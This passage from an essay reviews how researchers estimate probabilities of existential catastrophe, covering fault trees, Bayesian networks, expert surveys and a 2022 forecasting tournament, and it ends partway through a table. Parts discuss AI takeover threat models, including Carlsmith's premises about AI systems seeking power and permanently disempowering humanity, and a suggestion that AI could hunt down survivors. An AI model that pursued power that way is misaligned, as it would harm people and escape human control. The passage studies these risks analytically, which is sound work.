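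Estimates vary even for events closer to what has been recorded. Baum cites estimates that a solar storm like that of 1859 occurs about once in 100, 150 or 500 years. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared his own result with another and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

### Chains of events

An unprecedented disaster may be the last in a series of events that are easier to study. If each event makes the next possible, the probability of the disaster is the product of each event's probability given the events before it. In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war this way, using a sequence of four events that included a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

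This example of such a chain uses invented numbers. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a serious incident between nuclear powers, a 30% chance that the incident becomes a major crisis, a 20% chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and a 20% chance that full-scale war follows. Multiplying these gives a 0.12% chance of full-scale war each year, or about 11% over a century. If the true probabilities are all twice as high, the risk over a century is about 86%, and if they are all half as high, it is less than 1%.

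Small errors therefore multiply when they are all in the same direction, and an author's wish to seem moderate or alarming can affect every link. Beard and colleagues write that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". That may make his figure too low, but a reader cannot tell by how much. His chain also ends with war, so an estimate of extinction would need at least one more link.

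The most extreme disagreement that Beard and colleagues found concerns experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily, to study how a pandemic might start. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on this work, estimated the risk that it would cause a pandemic. So did Ron Fouchier, a virologist who conducted such experiments. Both sides used the same simple model, in which someone is infected in a laboratory and safety measures then fail to contain the virus, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

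If the whole gap came from those two probabilities, the estimates of each would have to differ by an average factor of more than 3,000. The two sides disagreed partly because Fouchier thought laboratories had become safer, so that old accident records exaggerated the danger. This is reasonable, but how much to correct for it is a matter of judgement. The model showed which steps the two sides disagreed about, but it did not bring their answers closer together.

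### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

To build a fault tree, engineers start with a possible disaster and work backwards to its potential causes. They join causes with an "or" gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" gate if all of them must occur. An accidental nuclear launch might require both a false alarm and a failure to recognise it in time. The false alarm could come from a faulty sensor or a misread rocket launch.

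If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, and a 2% chance that officers fail to recognise it as false, the tree gives a risk of 0.1% a year. This assumes the two are independent, but in a crisis officers may be more likely both to see attacks that aren't there and to believe they are real.

A Bayesian network can include this connection. Suppose one year in ten has a crisis. In crisis years, the chance of a false alarm is 23% and the chance of failing to recognise it is 11%, while in calm years they are 3% and 1%. The averages over all years are still 5% and 2%, but the annual risk is now 0.28%, almost three times the fault tree's estimate. About 90% of this risk comes from the crisis years, which suggests that governments should concentrate on preventing mistakes during crises.

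Researchers can also update a Bayesian network as new evidence arrives, including evidence from near misses. But they have to supply a probability for every connection, and where evidence is thin, the result depends heavily on their starting values. According to Beard and colleagues, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly by 2020.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their 90% range ran from 0.001% to 7% a year. If the rate stayed constant, the risk over a century would be 0.1% at the low end of that range and nearly 100% at the high end.

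Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, worry that officials who see such a wide range will decide that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. They argue that the high upper limit is a reason to give the risk more attention. They are right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. But the upper limit is not an estimate, and quoting 7% alone misrepresents the study as badly as quoting only 0.001%.

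### Collider risk and flawed arguments

Physicists calculated very low probabilities of catastrophe from particle colliders in advance. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, lists three scenarios that a technical report examined. The collisions might produce a black hole that swallowed the planet, a "strangelet" that converted ordinary matter into a strange form, or a change in the vacuum of space that spread outwards at the speed of light.

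The simplest reassurance is that the Earth still exists even though cosmic rays have caused violent collisions throughout the history of the Solar System. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that this argument is subject to the anthropic shadow, since nobody could observe a destroyed Earth. They avoided the problem by using the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

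In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent recalls a bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth. Multiplied by the world's population in 2000, that bound allows for an expected loss of about 100,000 lives, and far more if future people count. Kent criticises CERN physicists for arguing that an experiment is "safe enough" because its risk is small or no worse than natural extinction risks. The true probability could be much lower than the upper bound, or zero, but Kent is right that a bound of this size was not enough to show that the experiment was acceptable.

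A very low calculated risk also raises the question of whether the calculation is right. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

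Given the miscalculation behind the Castle Bravo test, a one in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed does not look especially pessimistic. But a flawed argument does not make disaster likely, since most experiments would be harmless even if nobody had analysed them. The best safeguard against a flawed argument is a second one that does not share its assumptions. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a one in a million chance that both are.

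### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates and rated ten methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the available evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what people don't know. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could apply it. Utility is how much the results help with decisions and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
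|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
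| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted combination of opinions | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements, and Beard and colleagues were less sure of some than of others. No method did well on everything. The method that did best adapts existing large scientific models, such as those of the climate or influenza. It requires specialists who know the model well. Scientists also rarely build such models to study catastrophes, so an extreme outcome may reflect a real danger or a breakdown in the model.

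Beard and colleagues were more troubled by how researchers choose among published figures. They found that scholars of existential risk often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, many cite the same estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, which is higher than most others and which volcanologists tend to regard as pessimistic.

Baum replied to the review in 2020. He explains in a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) that estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe requires studying severity too, because the probability is the chance that an event happens multiplied by the chance that it is bad enough to count. Suppose there is a 30% chance of nuclear war this century, and that one such war in ten would destroy civilisation and one in a thousand would kill everyone. The risk of collapse is then 3% and the risk of extinction is 0.03%.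 An author who writes only of "catastrophe" could mean either.

Baum also noted that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use, and he questioned whether people always need a number. If a measure reduces a risk and has no disadvantages, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Officials may also learn more from the analysis behind a figure than from the figure. Many safety measures can be justified without a number, but a number becomes important when measures compete for money or carry risks of their own.

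In their response, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agreed with him. They added that terms such as "existential catastrophe" involve value judgements, so deciding how severe an event must be to qualify is not a purely scientific matter. They also thought that researchers could improve many estimates with little extra effort. In their view, whether a figure is good enough depends on its purpose, since a rough number may be adequate for starting a discussion but not for dividing a budget.

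### Signs of a bad estimate

An estimate without a range is suspect, because none of these methods can produce an exact figure for extinction. Beard and colleagues think researchers leave out the uncertainty partly to protect their reputations, since a number stated with confidence seems more credible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles uncertainty better, using one set of terms in its reports for how likely an outcome is and another for how confident the scientists are in that judgement.

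It is also a bad sign if the author doesn't state how severe the outcome would be, or if the severity changes between the data and the conclusion. Evidence that a single nuclear explosion is likely, for example, is not evidence that everyone will die.

Finally, authors should state the reference class for an estimate, meaning the past cases they treat as comparable. For a laboratory accident, this could be every recorded infection or only those in modern high-security laboratories. For natural extinction, it could be *Homo sapiens* or the whole genus, which changes the bound tenfold. If there are no comparable cases, authors should say so and explain what the estimate is based on instead.

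## Estimating probabilities from expert judgement

Most published estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics, advanced AI and future inventions are judgements, as are many of the numbers used in chains of events and fault trees.

A judgement can be good evidence if the person making it has learned from past mistakes. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field, and that short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes are hard to find.

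It is also unclear who the experts are. A virologist knows how viruses spread, but judging whether the last survivors of a pandemic could feed themselves requires knowledge of farming and remote islands. Someone who builds AI systems has no special knowledge of how armies and governments would respond to a dangerous one.

### One person's number

Martin Rees's even odds that civilisation survives this century and Toby Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years are individual judgements. Both gave their reasons in a book, but no calculation connects those reasons to the numbers. A reader could accept every fact in Ord's *The Precipice* and still put the risk at one in sixty.

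A single figure can also rest on an unstated assumption about what people will do. Beard and colleagues generally treat published estimates as based on the assumption that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they do now, and suspect that the estimates are too high as a result. Ord already allows for the extra effort he expects, so lowering his figure for this reason would count that effort twice. An estimate may even change the risk if it alarms governments into acting.

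### Breaking the judgement into steps

An author can make a judgement easier to examine by splitting it into parts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that have advanced abilities and can plan strategically | 65% |
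| They have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
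| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting the estimate into premises lets critics identify where they disagree with it. A critic who gives the third premise a 10% chance and accepts the other probabilities gets a risk of 1.3%, while one who doubles only the fifth premise's probability gets about 10%.

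Splitting a judgement into steps can make the final estimate too low. People are reluctant to write down numbers close to 100%, and the effect of this caution grows with every step. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the whole chain has a 53% chance, but a cautious person who gives each step 70% will get 12%. People also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, they would evidently be hard to control, so a further loss of control should look more likely than it does today. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out catastrophes caused by people who deliberately misuse AI.

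The opposite error is just as easy to make, because people are also reluctant to write down numbers close to zero. Suppose five steps each have a true probability of 90% and the sixth has one of 1%. The chance of all six happening is then about 0.6%, but someone who gives the sixth step 20%, thinking that sounds sceptical enough, will get 12%. Leaving out a necessary step that has a 50% chance also doubles the estimate.

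The product of the step probabilities doesn't show which error someone has made. One check is to have the same person estimate the overall probability before working through the steps. If the two answers are far apart, at least one must be wrong, and looking for the reason may be more useful than either number.

### Surveys and selection

A survey reduces the effect of any one person's unusual views, but it can't remove a bias that most respondents share, so its results depend heavily on who answers.

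In 2008 researchers surveyed attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. People who go to such a conference already think the subject is important, so they are likely to give higher estimates than other scientists would. The organisers also left out blank answers, some of which may have come from people who thought the risk was zero.

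AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a much broader population in autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and most did not work on safety. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

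Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, which could skew the results. Suppose that 30% of a field think the risk is 20% and the other 70% think it is 1%. The median for the whole field is 1%. If the worried researchers are three times as likely to reply, they make up 56% of the respondents, and the median rises to 20%. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply to this survey. Some people probably ignored the invitation because they had no interest in the subject, but others may have been too busy or found the questions too speculative.

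The selection is much stronger in a survey from February 2026, whose 59 respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk about to attend a private summit. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the mean is higher than the median because nine people answered 70% or more.

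People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to make a career of preventing the danger, so a survey of such people will produce high estimates whether or not the danger is real. Philosophers of religion are more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, partly because belief draws people to the subject. But these survey respondents have also spent longer on the question than most AI researchers, and some may have become worried because of what they learned, which a survey can't distinguish from having been worried at the start.

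The 2026 respondents also understood the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Part of the 25% may therefore cover outcomes that are not existential catastrophes.

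### A tournament with arguments

Unlike surveys, structured expert elicitation requires experts to explain their answers and respond to each other. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts first answer alone. An organiser then shows them the group's answers and reasons, usually without names, and they answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to admit a change of mind. Beard and colleagues think researchers on existential risk should use Delphi and similar techniques more often.

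The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The institute hoped to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at estimating probabilities.

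The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally looked at another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

Accurate long-range forecasts were hard to reward, because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction and few people would wait until 2100 for one. The institute instead offered money for arguments that helped persuade other participants and for accurate forecasts of nearer events. It also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' forecasts correctly. The idea is that if everyone expects everyone else to reason carefully, the best way to guess their answers is to work out the most reasonable one. But a participant who knows that the others share a mistaken belief will score better by predicting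 forecasts that reflect it.

The tournament asked about two outcomes. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. These were the median forecasts for 2100, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
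|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe and six for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate suggests that experts thought about 30% of catastrophes would go on to kill nearly everyone, while superforecasters thought about 11% would. These percentages are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, the stage for which there is least evidence.

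Neither outcome matches the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers a permanent dictatorship but not a disaster from which humanity recovers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* overlooks this difference when it treats Ord's one in six as a chance of extinction, sixteen times the superforecasters' estimate. The definitions explain some of that gap, but nobody can calculate how much because the tournament did not ask about outcomes such as permanent dictatorship.

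The institute's report gives a confidence interval for each median, and some of them look surprisingly narrow. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, the upper end is only about twice the lower end. The interval shows how precisely the institute measured the typical superforecaster's opinion, and it would be just as narrow if they were all wrong. Individual opinions varied widely. For extinction caused by AI, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding a few people who answered exactly zero.

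### Why the two sides did not converge

Hardly anyone changed their mind during four months of discussion, even with money offered for persuasive arguments, and the experts and superforecasters remained about as far apart as before. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, more so when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be.

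The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the most worried participants were used to being around people who gave high numbers. They don't show that these participants' own numbers were wrong, and sceptics also tend to look for confirmation.

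Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when they should have focused it on a few points of real disagreement. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the small fraction of participants he met. Many superforecasters he talked to suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled in the online discussion of the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

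More time might not have led to more agreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a later study that paired concerned and sceptical forecasters for 50 to 100 hours each. Their views did not converge much either.

The two groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments are a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an unusual activity for professors, so the experts who stayed may have been more interested in existential risk than their colleagues. Their median of 6% may therefore not be close to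 what a random sample of biologists, computer scientists and nuclear specialists would give.

Participants who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for biological and nuclear dangers. Learning a lot about AI would not in itself give someone a reason to worry more about nuclear weapons. One possible explanation is that people's general view of how fragile the world is affects their answer to every question. If so, adding up one person's estimates for several threats counts that view several times, and the total is less reliable than one based on separate evidence for each threat.

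The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute was testing whether this skill might be an early sign of reliable long-term forecasting. But people with typical opinions can easily predict what others think by assuming that others agree with them. Low estimates were typical in this tournament, so the participants who gave them may have predicted others' forecasts well only for that reason.

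Some other forecasters with good records have given higher estimates than the superforecasters. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the estimate for almost the same kind of global catastrophe was 30% in the summer of 2022, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Metaculus is popular with people who worry about existential risk, so it has its own selection effect. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that some of the most successful groups in another forecasting contest also gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. These few cases cast doubt on the idea that skilled forecasters agree on a low number.

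Karger told Rodriguez that both groups might be wrong, but that stating their beliefs gives other people something definite to disagree with. He compares this to the surveys that have recorded American economists' inflation forecasts since the 1960s. Unlike forecasts of existential risk, however, inflation forecasts can be checked against the true rate every year.

### What happened by 2025

The tournament did include some short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared the forecasts with what happened. The two groups were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was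 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did much worse.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what actually happened on four measures of progress.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
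| The score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so giving a low probability to something that later happened is not always a mistake. Here, though, all four results went the same way. The fact that AI improved faster than people expected could explain all of them, so they amount to one large surprise rather than four separate ones.

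On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They might have been more accurate than superforecasters overall if the tournament had asked more questions about AI and fewer about energy.

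The institute calls the superforecasters "more pessimistic" about AI in this comparison because they expected less progress. A reader could equally call them more optimistic, because they also thought extinction was less likely than the other group did.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend. A rule that predicts no change would be right about existential catastrophe every year until one occurred, so its success on these questions is no reason to trust it to forecast one.

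The institute found almost no relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, though it had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The most accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk for 2100 than the least accurate. At least on this evidence, the claim that superforecasters are better at forecasting is not a reason to dismiss the experts' 6%, nor is the superforecasters' misjudgement of AI benchmarks a reason to dismiss their 1%.

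A relation may exist that 38 questions were too few to reveal. Short-term and long-term forecasting may also be different skills. Predicting next year's test score takes familiarity with recent trends, while predicting extinction takes a view about how societies behave under conditions that have never occurred.

Even survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence for a low estimate of the risk. Someone who now thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 6% or 1% would then still give the 6% figure a probability of about 49%. More informative evidence will have to come from earlier events. Another group of questions is due to be resolved in 2030, including some on global temperature, dangerous disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons.

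### How the wording changes the number

The wording of a question can change the answers more than any of these differences between groups. In the AI Impacts survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which version of the question they received. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similar disaster, and 10% when it asked about the same disaster caused specifically by people's inability to control AI systems.

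Those answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the different versions. But mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, just as adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing. A headline saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction depends partly on which version of the question its writer chose.

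The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public. The median respondent gave human extinction a 5% chance when asked for a percentage. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, when the survey asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events.

A percentage scale may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, so that 1% feels like the lowest serious answer. Odds may lead them to think of tiny numbers, because people usually see very long odds when they read about lotteries or lightning. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the examples had caused more of the change. One suggested separating the two by giving some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds. If the examples matter most, people who read that lightning kills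 0.0003% of us should give low answers even in percentages.

An employee of the institute said in the same discussion that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. He expected it to be smaller for experts, who had mostly formed an opinion already, and for superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would be enormous. The tournament's participants also had possible anchors, since their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. Karger told Rodriguez that nobody yet knows how to collect reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

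This uncertainty matters more for low estimates than for high ones. Moving someone from 60% to 6% would take a lot of persuasion. But a person who thinks extinction is "possible, but very unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in 50,000 on another without noticing any difference. A 1% risk would make extinction a leading concern for any government, while a risk of 1 in 50,000 might not.

Researchers can also misreport the answers to their own carefully worded questions. In 2025 the institute started a regular panel of AI experts and asked them about three scenarios for 2030, in which AI makes slow, moderate or rapid progress. In its first report, the institute stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to describing the world.

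An expected share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. An expert could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of a divided panel to say that it was. The closest scenario may also be a poor match for what happens, so even the probability that a scenario will be the closest would differ from the probability that it will come true. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report, but at least one summary still gives the 23% as the chance of very rapid progress.

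## Ranking the threats

People who disagree about the total risk may still agree about which threats are largest. The table compares three sets of estimates. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians from the Oxford conference. Ord's figures come from *The Precipice*, and the rest are medians from the 2022 tournament. Rose Hadshar wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. A dash means there is no separate figure.

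| Threat | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2022 experts: extinction by 2100 | 2022 superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 2022 experts: over 10% of people killed | 2022 superforecasters: over 10% of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
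| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Climate change | – | 0.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 1% |
| All threats | 19% | 16.7% | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9% |

The columns measure different outcomes, so comparing the order within each column is safer than comparing numbers across a row. Even the order is doubtful in the expert columns, because different people supplied each row: about 30 AI specialists, 13 nuclear specialists and only 7 specialists in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every type of expert group rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. But the specialists' median estimates of extinction risk in their own subjects were higher for engineered pandemics than for nuclear war.

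AI comes first or joint first in every column except the last. Ord and the superforecasters agree on only part of the order, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between the threats. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at about five times. Ord is also fairly optimistic about nuclear war, with an estimate less than a fifth of the nuclear specialists', although his covers more outcomes.

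Some critics would not rank AI first. Hadshar lists an estimate for AI of 0.0005% by 2120, from *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020). Replacing Ord's estimate with this one would move AI from the top of his column to the bottom.

### How nanotechnology left the list

In 2008, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the top-ranked threat. The fear was of molecular manufacturing, which would build products with atomic precision. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) distinguished it from ordinary nanoscale materials, which they thought posed no new kind of risk. Bostrom (2009) wrote that molecular manufacturing might produce weapons that "dwarf both thermonuclear bombs and biowarfare agents". A 2015 report from the Global Challenges Foundation still included it among twelve risks. According to the news story *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology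 'threaten civilisation'*, the foundation worried that many groups could easily build large arsenals.

By 2022 the threat had almost disappeared from discussion. The tournament had no question about it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh gives it one sentence in his 2025 review.

Evidence explains part of this. Nobody has built the molecular assemblers that Joy expected by about 2020. But if the 5% risk had been spread evenly over the years from 2008 to 2100, fourteen years without a disaster would have reduced it only to about 4%. Slow progress also suggests that the technology will arrive later, which justifies a larger reduction, though probably not to zero. Nobody has ruled out the danger by calculation, as physicists did with atmospheric ignition.

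Attention seems to explain the rest. Some tournament participants mentioned tiny robots as one way an AI system might kill everyone, so part of the old fear now counts as a risk from AI. Once organisers stop asking about a threat, nobody can tell whether informed people still consider it serious.

AI's share of the total estimated risk grew from about a quarter in 2008 to three fifths in Ord's estimates and half in the experts'. But the later estimates of extinction from AI are lower than the 5% of 2008, and only Ord's figure, which covers more than extinction, is higher. Rapid progress in AI since 2008 is good evidence that powerful systems may arrive sooner, but weaker evidence about what they would do. The 2008 and 2022 estimates also came from different groups of people, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

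### Ord's later revision

In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) describes how four of the largest risks had changed since he wrote his book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because countries had made progress on emissions and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. The risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a new arms race was possible.

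He thought the risks from pandemics and AI had each risen in some ways and fallen in others. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions but also led to faster vaccine development. AI developers had turned from agents that learn by trial and error to language models, and the public had become much more aware of the dangers.

These are directions of change, not new probabilities, but Ord gave climate change and nuclear war the same figure in 2020, so nuclear war should now rank higher. The top of his list is harder to change, because nuclear risk would have to grow more than thirtyfold to overtake his 2020 figure for engineered pandemics.

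### How severe a disaster has to be

The order also depends on the severity threshold, the least harm that counts. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about three levels:

| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
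| AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

AI ranks as the least likely threat to kill a million people but the joint most likely to cause extinction. The median respondent thought AI just as likely to kill everyone as to kill a billion people, which suggests that they expected any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. Natural pandemics drop from first place at a million deaths to last at extinction.

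Definitions of a global catastrophe vary widely. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites one that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at the death of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 17 million and 100 million people, meets the first definition but not the second.

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. In discussions summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants noted that a nuclear war would mostly strike the northern hemisphere and that nobody was likely to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI ranks higher for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, though some participants argued that it would have little reason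 to make the effort.

The ranking also depends on how threats are grouped. The 2008 respondents gave all wars together a 4% chance of causing extinction, so "war" would rank above engineered pandemics, while "nuclear war" ranks below them. AI and biological threats are also hard to separate. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain capabilities. An epidemic that someone started with the help of AI could count as either kind of threat.

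### Extinction or expected deaths

Ranking threats by expected deaths means multiplying the number of people each outcome would kill by its probability, then adding up the results for each threat. The superforecasters' medians allow a rough estimate. If extinction kills 8 billion people and a lesser catastrophe kills 2 billion on average, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI contributes about 30 million expected deaths, and the remaining 1.75% chance of catastrophe contributes 35 million.

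The tournament had no matching question on climate change, so the climate row uses invented numbers: a 0.001% chance of extinction, and a million deaths a year for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

| Threat | Chance of extinction | Rank | Expected deaths by 2100 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
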